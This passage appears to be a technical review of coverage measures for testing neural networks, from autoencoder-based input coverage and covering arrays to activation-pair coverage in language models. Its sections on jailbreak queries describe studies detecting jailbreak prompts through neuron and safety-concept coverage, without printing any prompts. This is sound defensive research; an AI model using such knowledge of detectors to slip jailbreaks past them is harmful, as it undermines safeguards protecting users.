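Images with a missing pair were clearly harder, but most errors occurred in the other images. At 45 degrees, images with a missing pair accounted for only about a quarter of the errors, because there were far fewer such images.

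Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting the claim by Li and colleagues that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural images. The results support their own measure, but Li and colleagues were criticising coverage of a network's internal units, which this experiment did not measure. Coverage of the factors chosen by people also did not correlate with errors without the autoencoder's map.

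### Letting a second network choose the features

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) relies entirely on a generative model to describe the images. Its measure, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), uses a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. For handwritten zeros, one latent variable might correspond to slant and another to stroke thickness.

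The latent variables belong to the autoencoder, and IDC does not use the neurons of the network under test. So two classifiers tested on the same images get the same IDC score, even if one is excellent and the other has random weights.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Discard test images that do not resemble the training data.
2. Encode the remaining images, and ignore any latent variable that hardly changes from image to image.
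3. Divide each remaining variable into intervals that are equally likely. Training pushes the variables towards a standard normal distribution, so for four intervals the limits are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. An image with latent values of −0.3 and 1.2 falls in the second interval of the first variable and the fourth interval of the second.
4. Count the t-way combinations of intervals that the images produce, and divide by the number that are possible.

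Dola mostly used triples and 20 intervals per variable. Six variables have 20 triples, each with 20³ = 8,000 combinations, or 160,000 in total.

The last step partly solves the problem of unreachable combinations. In a normal distribution with several variables, nearly all points lie within a known range of distances from the centre. A solver can check which combinations fit into that range, and the total excludes the others. Some of the remaining combinations may still be unreachable, because real images can cluster in the middle of a variable's range and never fall in its outer intervals.

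To test whether IDC responds to variety, Dola used dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes whose size, position, rotation and form are known. She compared adding images with a new feature value to adding about nine times as many images with values already in the set. The new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. In one case, about 12,000 images of a new size raised median coverage from 60.6 to 70.9 percent, while about 221,000 more images of the old sizes raised it only to 63.2 percent. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

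This is good evidence that IDC measures variety and not just the number of images. The evidence linking it to faults is much weaker. Dola reports rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images, but each test set contained all of the previous one. Coverage and misclassifications could only rise as the sets grew, so a correlation close to 1 was almost guaranteed.

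In a separate, more informative experiment, Dola used a mutation tool to build faulty versions of a network and measured the share that each test set exposed.

| Test images | IDC coverage of triples (%) | Faulty networks exposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits leaning left | 36.3 | 100 |
| Digits leaning right | 32.8 | 93.3 |
| All digits | 59.3 | 100 |
| Footwear and bags | 25.2 | 91.9 |
| Clothing | 36.7 | 80.6 |
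| All fashion items | 57.0 | 100 |

Dola concludes that mutation testing is much less sensitive to variety than IDC is. The table is also evidence against using coverage to predict faults, at least faults of this kind. The left-leaning digits had much lower coverage than the full set but exposed as many faulty networks, and clothing had higher coverage than footwear and bags but exposed fewer.

Dola also compared IDC with six measures based on neurons. She started with the ordinary test images, added 1,000 generated images at a time from nine techniques, and recorded how much each score rose. IDC was significantly more responsive than neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage and one form of surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with those from training. The difference was not significant for strong neuron activation coverage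 or the other form of surprise coverage.

A larger rise in coverage does not mean that a measure is better at finding errors. The size of the rise depends partly on how much coverage was left to gain, and Dola chose 20 intervals so that the ordinary test images would leave at least a fifth of the combinations uncovered. She compared IDC with measures of single neurons or of overall activations but not with DeepCT, so her results don't show whether IDC is better than neuron pairs.

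### From a covering array to pictures

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same latent variables to generate tests, with a method called CIT4DNN. The method builds a covering array in which each column is a latent variable and each entry is an interval. For each row, the program picks a point inside the row's intervals, adjusts it if it is too close to the centre or too far from it, and passes it to the decoder, which produces an image.

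A combination of neuron states may match no input, but a decoder accepts any combination of latent values and produces an image from it. For MNIST, with nine latent variables divided into 20 intervals each, 14,658 images covered every combination of intervals for any three variables. Random sampling from the same decoder needed about 100,000 images.

The advantage is far greater for rare images, which the program makes from points at unusual distances from the centre. In the rarest region tested, CIT4DNN covered all the triples with about 16,000 images in 74 seconds. Random sampling produced 1.5 billion points in an hour. Only about 158,000 of them were in the region, and these covered 88 percent of the triples.

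The generated digits were also varied by human standards. Dola and colleagues compared them with digits from DeepHyperion-CS, a generator that uses features people chose, such as brightness and slant. A set of both common and rare CIT4DNN images covered more combinations of those features, although CIT4DNN ran for less than two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour.

To count faults, they ran each image through two networks trained for the same task. For classifiers, any disagreement counted as a fault. For the two datasets where the networks output an angle, a disagreement counted only if the outputs had opposite signs and differed by a set margin.

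| Images | Faults among common images (%) | Faults among rarest images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| Fashion items | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| House numbers | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Aircraft on a runway | 12.9 | 17.0 |
| Simulated driving | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Rare images caused more disagreements in four of the five datasets. Some of the increase for rare digits may come from bad images, because two good classifiers may also disagree about a digit that people can't read. The study measured how realistic the images looked only for the common region. Guo and colleagues describe this as a general problem with black-box generators, which can produce images that no longer show what they are supposed to.

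The study also lacks a control for the covering array. The comparison with random sampling reports coverage and time but not faults, so it is unclear whether 14,658 images from the array reveal more faults than 14,658 random ones. The other comparison is with SINVAD, which searches a generative model for images that cause errors. On common digits, SINVAD found 842 faults in five hours and CIT4DNN found 671. Rearranging the array's columns to make a second batch raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 in under a minute. This is a strong result for speed, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that covering combinations is the reason.

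### How many failures does a small suite find?

Measuring what a reduced suite misses requires running the full one. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about photographs. They changed each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gives 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 joint tests per question. They ran all 400 tests for 1,500 questions on four models.

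They then selected the questions that a model answered correctly both without changes and with each change applied alone. Two Qwen models answered 29 and 26 percent of these questions incorrectly in at least one joint test, although only about 0.5 percent of the joint tests failed. In one example, the model correctly answered "Black" with either a slight blur or a few wrong characters in the question, but answered "Brown" with both.

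A pairwise covering array treats the type and strength of each change as four parameters and needs 25 tests. Wan and Wang compared 64 such arrays with other ways of choosing 25 tests. The figures give the percentage of vulnerable questions that each method found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average | 52.7 | 57.1 |
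| Strongest changes first | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80.0 | 80.2 |

The arrays did better than random choice, but testing the strongest changes first beat even the best of the 64 arrays for every model. Both methods begin by trying each of the 25 pairings of an image change with a text change once. The arrays spread these tests over different strengths, while strongest-first testing uses the maximum strength for all of them, so its lead must come mainly from the choice of strength.

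Testing only at maximum strength also missed failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at that strength, 14 and 11 percent still failed a different joint test. Many failures depend on a particular blur together with a particular edit, and so on all four parameters at once. Pair coverage doesn't guarantee that such a combination is tested, and covering every four-way combination here means running all 400.

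Averages are easier to predict. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model on the results of tests with one or two changes and uses it to estimate accuracy under three or four. If changes act independently, a network that stays correct on 90, 80 and 70 percent of images under three separate changes should be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 percent under all three. The trained model also allows for changes that interact. Its estimates had an overall error of less than 7 percent and needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the network. The estimates are useful for comparing operating conditions, but an error of several percent could easily hide a failure rate of 0.5 percent, and they do not identify which questions fail.

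M3-Test weakens the case for pair coverage of inputs, but Wan and Wang did not measure pairs of neurons, so it does not strengthen the case for those. The best method in their comparison used records of where earlier models had failed.

### Gaps that only one side can reveal

Input coverage can reveal a condition that is missing from both the training data and the tests, which internal coverage cannot. If a team lists snow as a type of weather and has no pictures of it, the table has an empty row. The team also knows from that row which pictures to collect, whereas a missing neuron pair only gives them two numbers to investigate. An autoencoder is less helpful than a list, because it learns from the same incomplete data and its latent variables do not always correspond to anything a person would recognise.

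Internal coverage can respond to an input feature that nobody thought to list, such as the white square that Usman and colleagues used to make a network answer 7. A table of digits, slants and stroke widths does not include the square, and an autoencoder trained on clean digits might ignore such a small mark or reject the image. Because the square changes the network's answer, it must also change some of the activations, although these may not form new on/off pairs.

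Only internal measurements can show how the network processes the listed conditions. If a driving network produces almost the same activations for a dry curve and an icy one, a record of those activations would show that the network hardly distinguishes them. The scenario table would still mark both as covered, and retraining the network would not change that.

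## Can activation combinations be measured in language models?

A tester could count activation combinations for pairs of neurons in a language model with a manageable amount of computation, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who tried seven other coverage measures on language models. Their group includes Lei Ma, the first author of DeepCT, but they left out DeepCT's measures because they thought these would take too much computation.

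### Seven measures on text

The models were transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part updates a token's numbers with information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part passes each token's numbers through ordinary layers of neurons. Most of the results are for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), which are small and old by 2026 standards. The tasks included sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, spotting duplicate questions, translation and summarisation.

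The seven measures were neuron coverage, three of the DeepGauge measures, NLC, a version of NLC that skips tests that would lower the score, and causality-aware coverage.

Ren and colleagues first checked whether changes that cause errors raise coverage more than harmless changes do. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One change left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other made it wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". The table shows how many percentage points each set of copies added to the coverage of the originals for decoder-only models, such as Llama-2.

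| Measure | Harmless copies | Erroneous copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Across all measures and model types, the erroneous copies added 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones, according to the study's summary. The results section also gives 0.28 percent, and averaging the published changes gives about 0.23 percentage points. All three differences are tiny. Based on the published changes, the harmless copies raised coverage about 95 percent as much as the erroneous ones did. Misspelled text seems to activate neurons in new ways whether or not it changes the answer.

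Neuron coverage at the highest threshold is a partial exception. In decoder-only models, the erroneous copies raised it by more than twice as much, but in encoder-only models such as BERT the two rises were similar, at 2.4 and 2.6 points.

Coverage was a better guide to variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two repetitive sets, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of those texts. One repetitive set was the same size as the varied set and the other was larger. A measure passed if the varied set scored highest and the larger repetitive set came second. This test is demanding because the varied set had to outscore a larger one. Measures passed in 26 of 33 settings for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

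The test of class balance compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 settings. The rise from 2,500 to 5,000 texts is nearly automatic, because adding texts cannot lower most of these scores. The higher coverage from two classes is more informative, because the number of texts was the same.

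Coverage also helped somewhat in generating tests. Random changes to 1,000 starting texts, such as swapping in synonyms or changing the tense, gave 1,589 adversarial examples in 10,000 attempts. The guided versions kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again:

| Guidance | Adversarial examples in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
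| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from using all three is therefore 4.56 percentage points. The study's introduction gives 3.35 percent instead, which matches none of these results.

Coverage guidance may not explain all of the gain. The unguided method appears to have altered only the original texts, while the guided versions altered some texts repeatedly, which can take them further from the original. A control that keeps altered texts at random would separate the effect of coverage guidance from that of repeated alteration. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) included such a control when testing nine coverage measures for language models. It reports that coverage guidance triggered failures more often than several existing techniques did.

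### What pairs and triples would cost

Computing t-way coverage takes exponential time only if t grows. For a fixed t, a layer of n neurons has at most n^t/t! combinations, each with 2^t configurations, so the time grows polynomially, with n² for pairs and n³ for triples. Ren and colleagues classified t-way coverage as exponential and tested only measures that take polynomial time.

Ren and colleagues tested NLC, which calculates a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, so the resources it needs grow with n², as they do for pair coverage. They could probably have tested pair coverage too. Their memory estimate for t-way coverage multiplies the size of the table by the number of tests, although all the tests can share one table.

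These are the costs for a layer of 4,096 neurons:

| t | Cells | Storage at one bit per cell | Cells to mark for each activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.5 million | 4 MB | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 92 billion | 11 GB | 11.4 billion |
| 4 | 187 trillion | 23 TB | 11.7 trillion |

The tables for pairs are easy to store. With one such layer in each of Llama-2's 32 blocks, they would take 134 MB. The tables for triples would take 366 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk but not in the memory of a single graphics processor.

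Updating the table also takes time, and the amount depends on how often the tester updates it. If every token counts as a new activation pattern, the tester must mark 268 million pairs per token in 32 layers. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so marking pairs would add about 2 percent more operations, though slow memory access could make the real delay longer. Marking triples would require 366 billion marks per token, about 26 times the number of operations the model performs. If the tester instead records one pattern per text, marking triples takes fewer operations than running the model on any text longer than about 26 tokens.

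Storing the activations themselves would take far more space. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that storing the activations from 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 MB per query. A pair table avoids this, because the tester can mark its cells while the model runs and then discard the activations.

### Choosing the neurons, tokens and threshold

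DeepCT's networks had an obvious list of neurons, but several parts of a transformer could be counted as neurons. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part), the combined output of those heads, and both layers of the feed-forward part. They exclude the queries, keys and values, the intermediate numbers from which attention calculates its output. Xie and colleagues reduce each attention head's output to a single number, such as its mean or variance. Pairing these numbers would keep the table very small, since the 32 heads in one of Llama-2's layers form only 496 pairs, but heads with very different outputs can have the same mean.

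The tester must also decide what counts as one test, because a neuron has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all tokens. This mostly loses detail for single neurons, but it can make pairs appear to have configurations that never occurred. Suppose one neuron outputs 3 for the first token and 0 for the second, and another outputs 0 and then 3. Both average 1.5, so the pair counts as (on, on), although the neurons were never on at the same token. This differs from what DeepCT measured, though it may still be meaningful, since attention carries information between tokens.

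One of the measures used by Xie and colleagues counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold at any step while the model writes its answer. Questions from a single category already gave a score of 91 percent on this measure in the smaller Llama-2 model. The same rule could cover pair configurations even faster. If neurons switched independently and were on half the time, a text of 20 tokens would leave only 0.3 percent of the pair configurations uncovered. Real neurons do not behave this way, but a long answer would still count as many tests, so a score would mean little without the number of tokens.

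Zhou and colleagues compared token positions and found that the last token of the query best distinguished between query types. In the larger models, the differences between query types shrank as the answer went on. Using only that token gives one pattern per query and reduces computation, but it misses anything that goes wrong later in the answer.

Zero is also a less natural threshold in a transformer. Attention outputs can be negative, and many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so activations are rarely exactly zero. If a positive activation counts as on, −5 counts as off, even though it can affect the next layer as much as 5 does. A tester could use three states instead: strongly negative, near zero and strongly positive. Each pair of neurons would then have nine configurations, for a total of about 75 million across all pairs of 4,096 neurons.

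Someone would still have to choose the boundaries between those states. Zhou and colleagues used neuron coverage thresholds of 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for four models because the models' activations differed so much in scale. In Ren and colleagues' classification experiments, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut the original texts' coverage of Llama-2 from 96.6 to 37.1 percent.

### Ordinary and jailbreak queries

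A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to produce. Zhou and colleagues checked whether such prompts activate different neurons from ordinary queries. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries, added 500 of another kind, and measured the relative rise in neuron coverage. These are averages over four models, for the attention layers:

| Added queries | Rise in neuron coverage (%) |
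|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary queries | 3.2 |
| Plain harmful requests | 6.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 15.2 |

In the feed-forward layers, jailbreaks raised neuron coverage by only 3 percent. Zhou and colleagues also trained a detector on the number of active neurons in each block, and it classified 93.6 percent of queries correctly on average across three models. The detector does not use information about which neurons are active together.

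The higher coverage may come more from the wording of jailbreaks than from the harm they cause. Many contain long, unusual instructions, which Zhou and colleagues mention as a possible reason. Neuron coverage rose most, by 24 percent, in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training, so the effect does not depend on getting past a learned refusal. Adding 500 harmless queries with equally unusual wording would show how much of the rise comes from wording.

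*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in the other direction, which started with harmful requests and added harmless ones. The average score of five neuron-based measures rose by 22 percent on one benchmark and 43 percent on another. On the second benchmark, adding successful jailbreaks raised it by only 13 percent. The measures thus respond to whatever is new to the test set, whether it is harmful or harmless.

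Pair coverage would probably respond the same way, because in a wide layer any neuron that switches for the first time adds thousands of new configurations, whether the text is dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

Whole activation patterns are no more useful for text queries than they were for photographs. Even when Zhou and colleagues recorded only the most active neuron in each layer, 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns in Llama-2's attention layers.

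### Interactions between words

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, took a different approach to combinations in transformers. Their measure includes attention weights, which link pairs of words. For tokens i and j, the weight is

α_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers that the network calculates from the two tokens, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the scores for all j into positive shares that add up to 1, so the weight α_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. For example, in a review that calls a film "not good", the weight between those two words may matter a great deal.

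The method applies k-multisection coverage to each attention weight and to each number in the tokens' representations. For texts of up to 128 tokens, BERT has about 2.4 million attention weights and 1.3 million representation values to cover. To reduce this number, Sekhon and colleagues train two masks that identify the words and word pairs that most affect the network's answers. Coverage then counts only the sections that belong to those words and pairs.

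This captures interactions between words but not combinations of activations. It records whether the weight between "not" and "good" has been high, but not whether a second weight was high at the same time. The formula also counts masked-out items in the total, so the score cannot reach 100 percent if the masks exclude anything.

Sekhon and colleagues used the measure to shorten test sets by discarding any test that did not raise coverage. They report that this removed more than 60 percent of the tests and raised the failure rate of the remaining sentiment tests by 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa, a related model. These figures use the best of ten coverage thresholds for each type of test. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa.

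Results at the best threshold can be misleading. In tests that changed people's names, BERT failed 5 percent of the original tests and 100 percent of those left at the best threshold, so the filter must have discarded at least 95 percent of them. The masks made little difference, since coverage without them gave a best-case gain of 13.51 points for BERT.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron in a language model often responds to unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a group of neurons and letting the groups overlap. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models. They found many features in superposition in the early layers, while the middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single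 feature.

Superposition is a good reason to count combinations. Suppose a layer of four neurons represents six features, each by activating a different pair of neurons, so that every neuron responds to three features. If one test text contains the feature for neurons 1 and 2, and another contains the feature for neurons 3 and 4, together they activate all four neurons. Neuron coverage is then 100 percent, even though the tests contain only two of the six features. Counting the pairs that are active together correctly gives two out of six.

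The count goes wrong if both features occur in the same text, because all four neurons are then on and the tester marks all six pairs as covered. Averaging over tokens makes this more likely, because a longer text usually contains more features.

Pairs may also be too small to identify real features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of up to 128 neurons that are necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution to an answer. The search found such groups for 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for random groups. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough for about 6.7 percent. The search may have missed other small groups, but these results give no reason to expect that two or three neurons are usually enough.

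### Counting features instead

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Less is Enough*, it converts a list of activations h into a much longer list of feature values z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

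z = ReLU(hW), ĥ = zWᵀ

Training adjusts the weights W to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations ĥ. The second penalises active features, so most values in z are exactly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can find out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most, or by changing it and observing the effect on the model.

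These features suit combinatorial testing better than neurons in one respect, because zero is again a natural threshold. But they aren't always different from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, a related method that uses sparse features to imitate part of a network, closely match single neurons.

Li and colleagues use sparse-autoencoder features to measure coverage one feature at a time. They run a large collection of reference texts through the model and list the features that are both active and relevant to the task. Coverage is the share of those features that a smaller data set also activates. They then generate texts to activate the missing features, much as DeepCT generates images for missing configurations.

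Their purpose is to choose training data, not to find errors. Coverage correlated at 0.95 with the performance of models trained on the data, and 2,000 generated examples gave results comparable to 300,000 from another method. These results are encouraging for feature coverage as a measure of variety, but a good training set is not necessarily a good set of tests.

Wei and colleagues propose what appears to be the only published measure for language models that counts which units have been active together. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model and use principal component analysis to reduce the activations to 64 directions, which they call safety concepts. Pairwise concept coverage is then

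(number of concept pairs that are both above a threshold for at least one prompt) / C(64, 2)

There are 2,016 pairs in total. Unlike DeepCT's dense coverage, this measure counts only the (on, on) combination, in which both concepts are active, so the score can fall below 25 percent. A set of prompts that activates every concept but never two at once scores zero.

Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests and compared the scores. The figures are relative increases, averaged over three models, on the first of their two benchmarks.

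| Added prompts | Coverage of single concepts (%) | Coverage of concept pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Paraphrases | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Paraphrases and harmless prompts barely raise single-concept or pair coverage, but they do raise the neuron-based measures. Pair coverage behaves much like single-concept coverage, though, and jailbreaks raise it only slightly more than other harmful requests do. In Vicuna, one of the three models, the other harmful requests raise it more. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter more than the choice between single concepts and pairs.

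The threshold is a problem for this measure too. With the same threshold for every model, the initial prompts covered 45 percent of the pairs in Vicuna, 48 percent in Llama-2 and 100 percent in Qwen, so no further prompt could raise Qwen's score. Wei and colleagues also offer a version that sets thresholds from the 100 initial prompts.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Reversing it gives an equally valid component, but different prompts then exceed the threshold, so whether a concept counts as active can depend on which sign the software chose. Counting all four configurations would reduce this dependence and require only 8,064 cells.

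Nobody appears to have measured test coverage by counting pairs of sparse-autoencoder features. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses autoencoders with about 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B and about 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. The features in the larger autoencoder form 2.1 billion pairs, and a table recording only whether each pair has been active together would take about 270 MB. Updating the table for each token would be quick because few features are active at once. If 100 are active, they form only 4,950 pairs.

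Many of the 2.1 billion pairs may never occur in sensible text, so the share of all pairs covered would be hard to interpret. A tester could count only the pairs that occur in a collection of reference texts, as Li and colleagues do for single features. The collection would have to be very large, because two features that each occur in one text in 10,000, independently of each other, occur together in only one text in 100 million.
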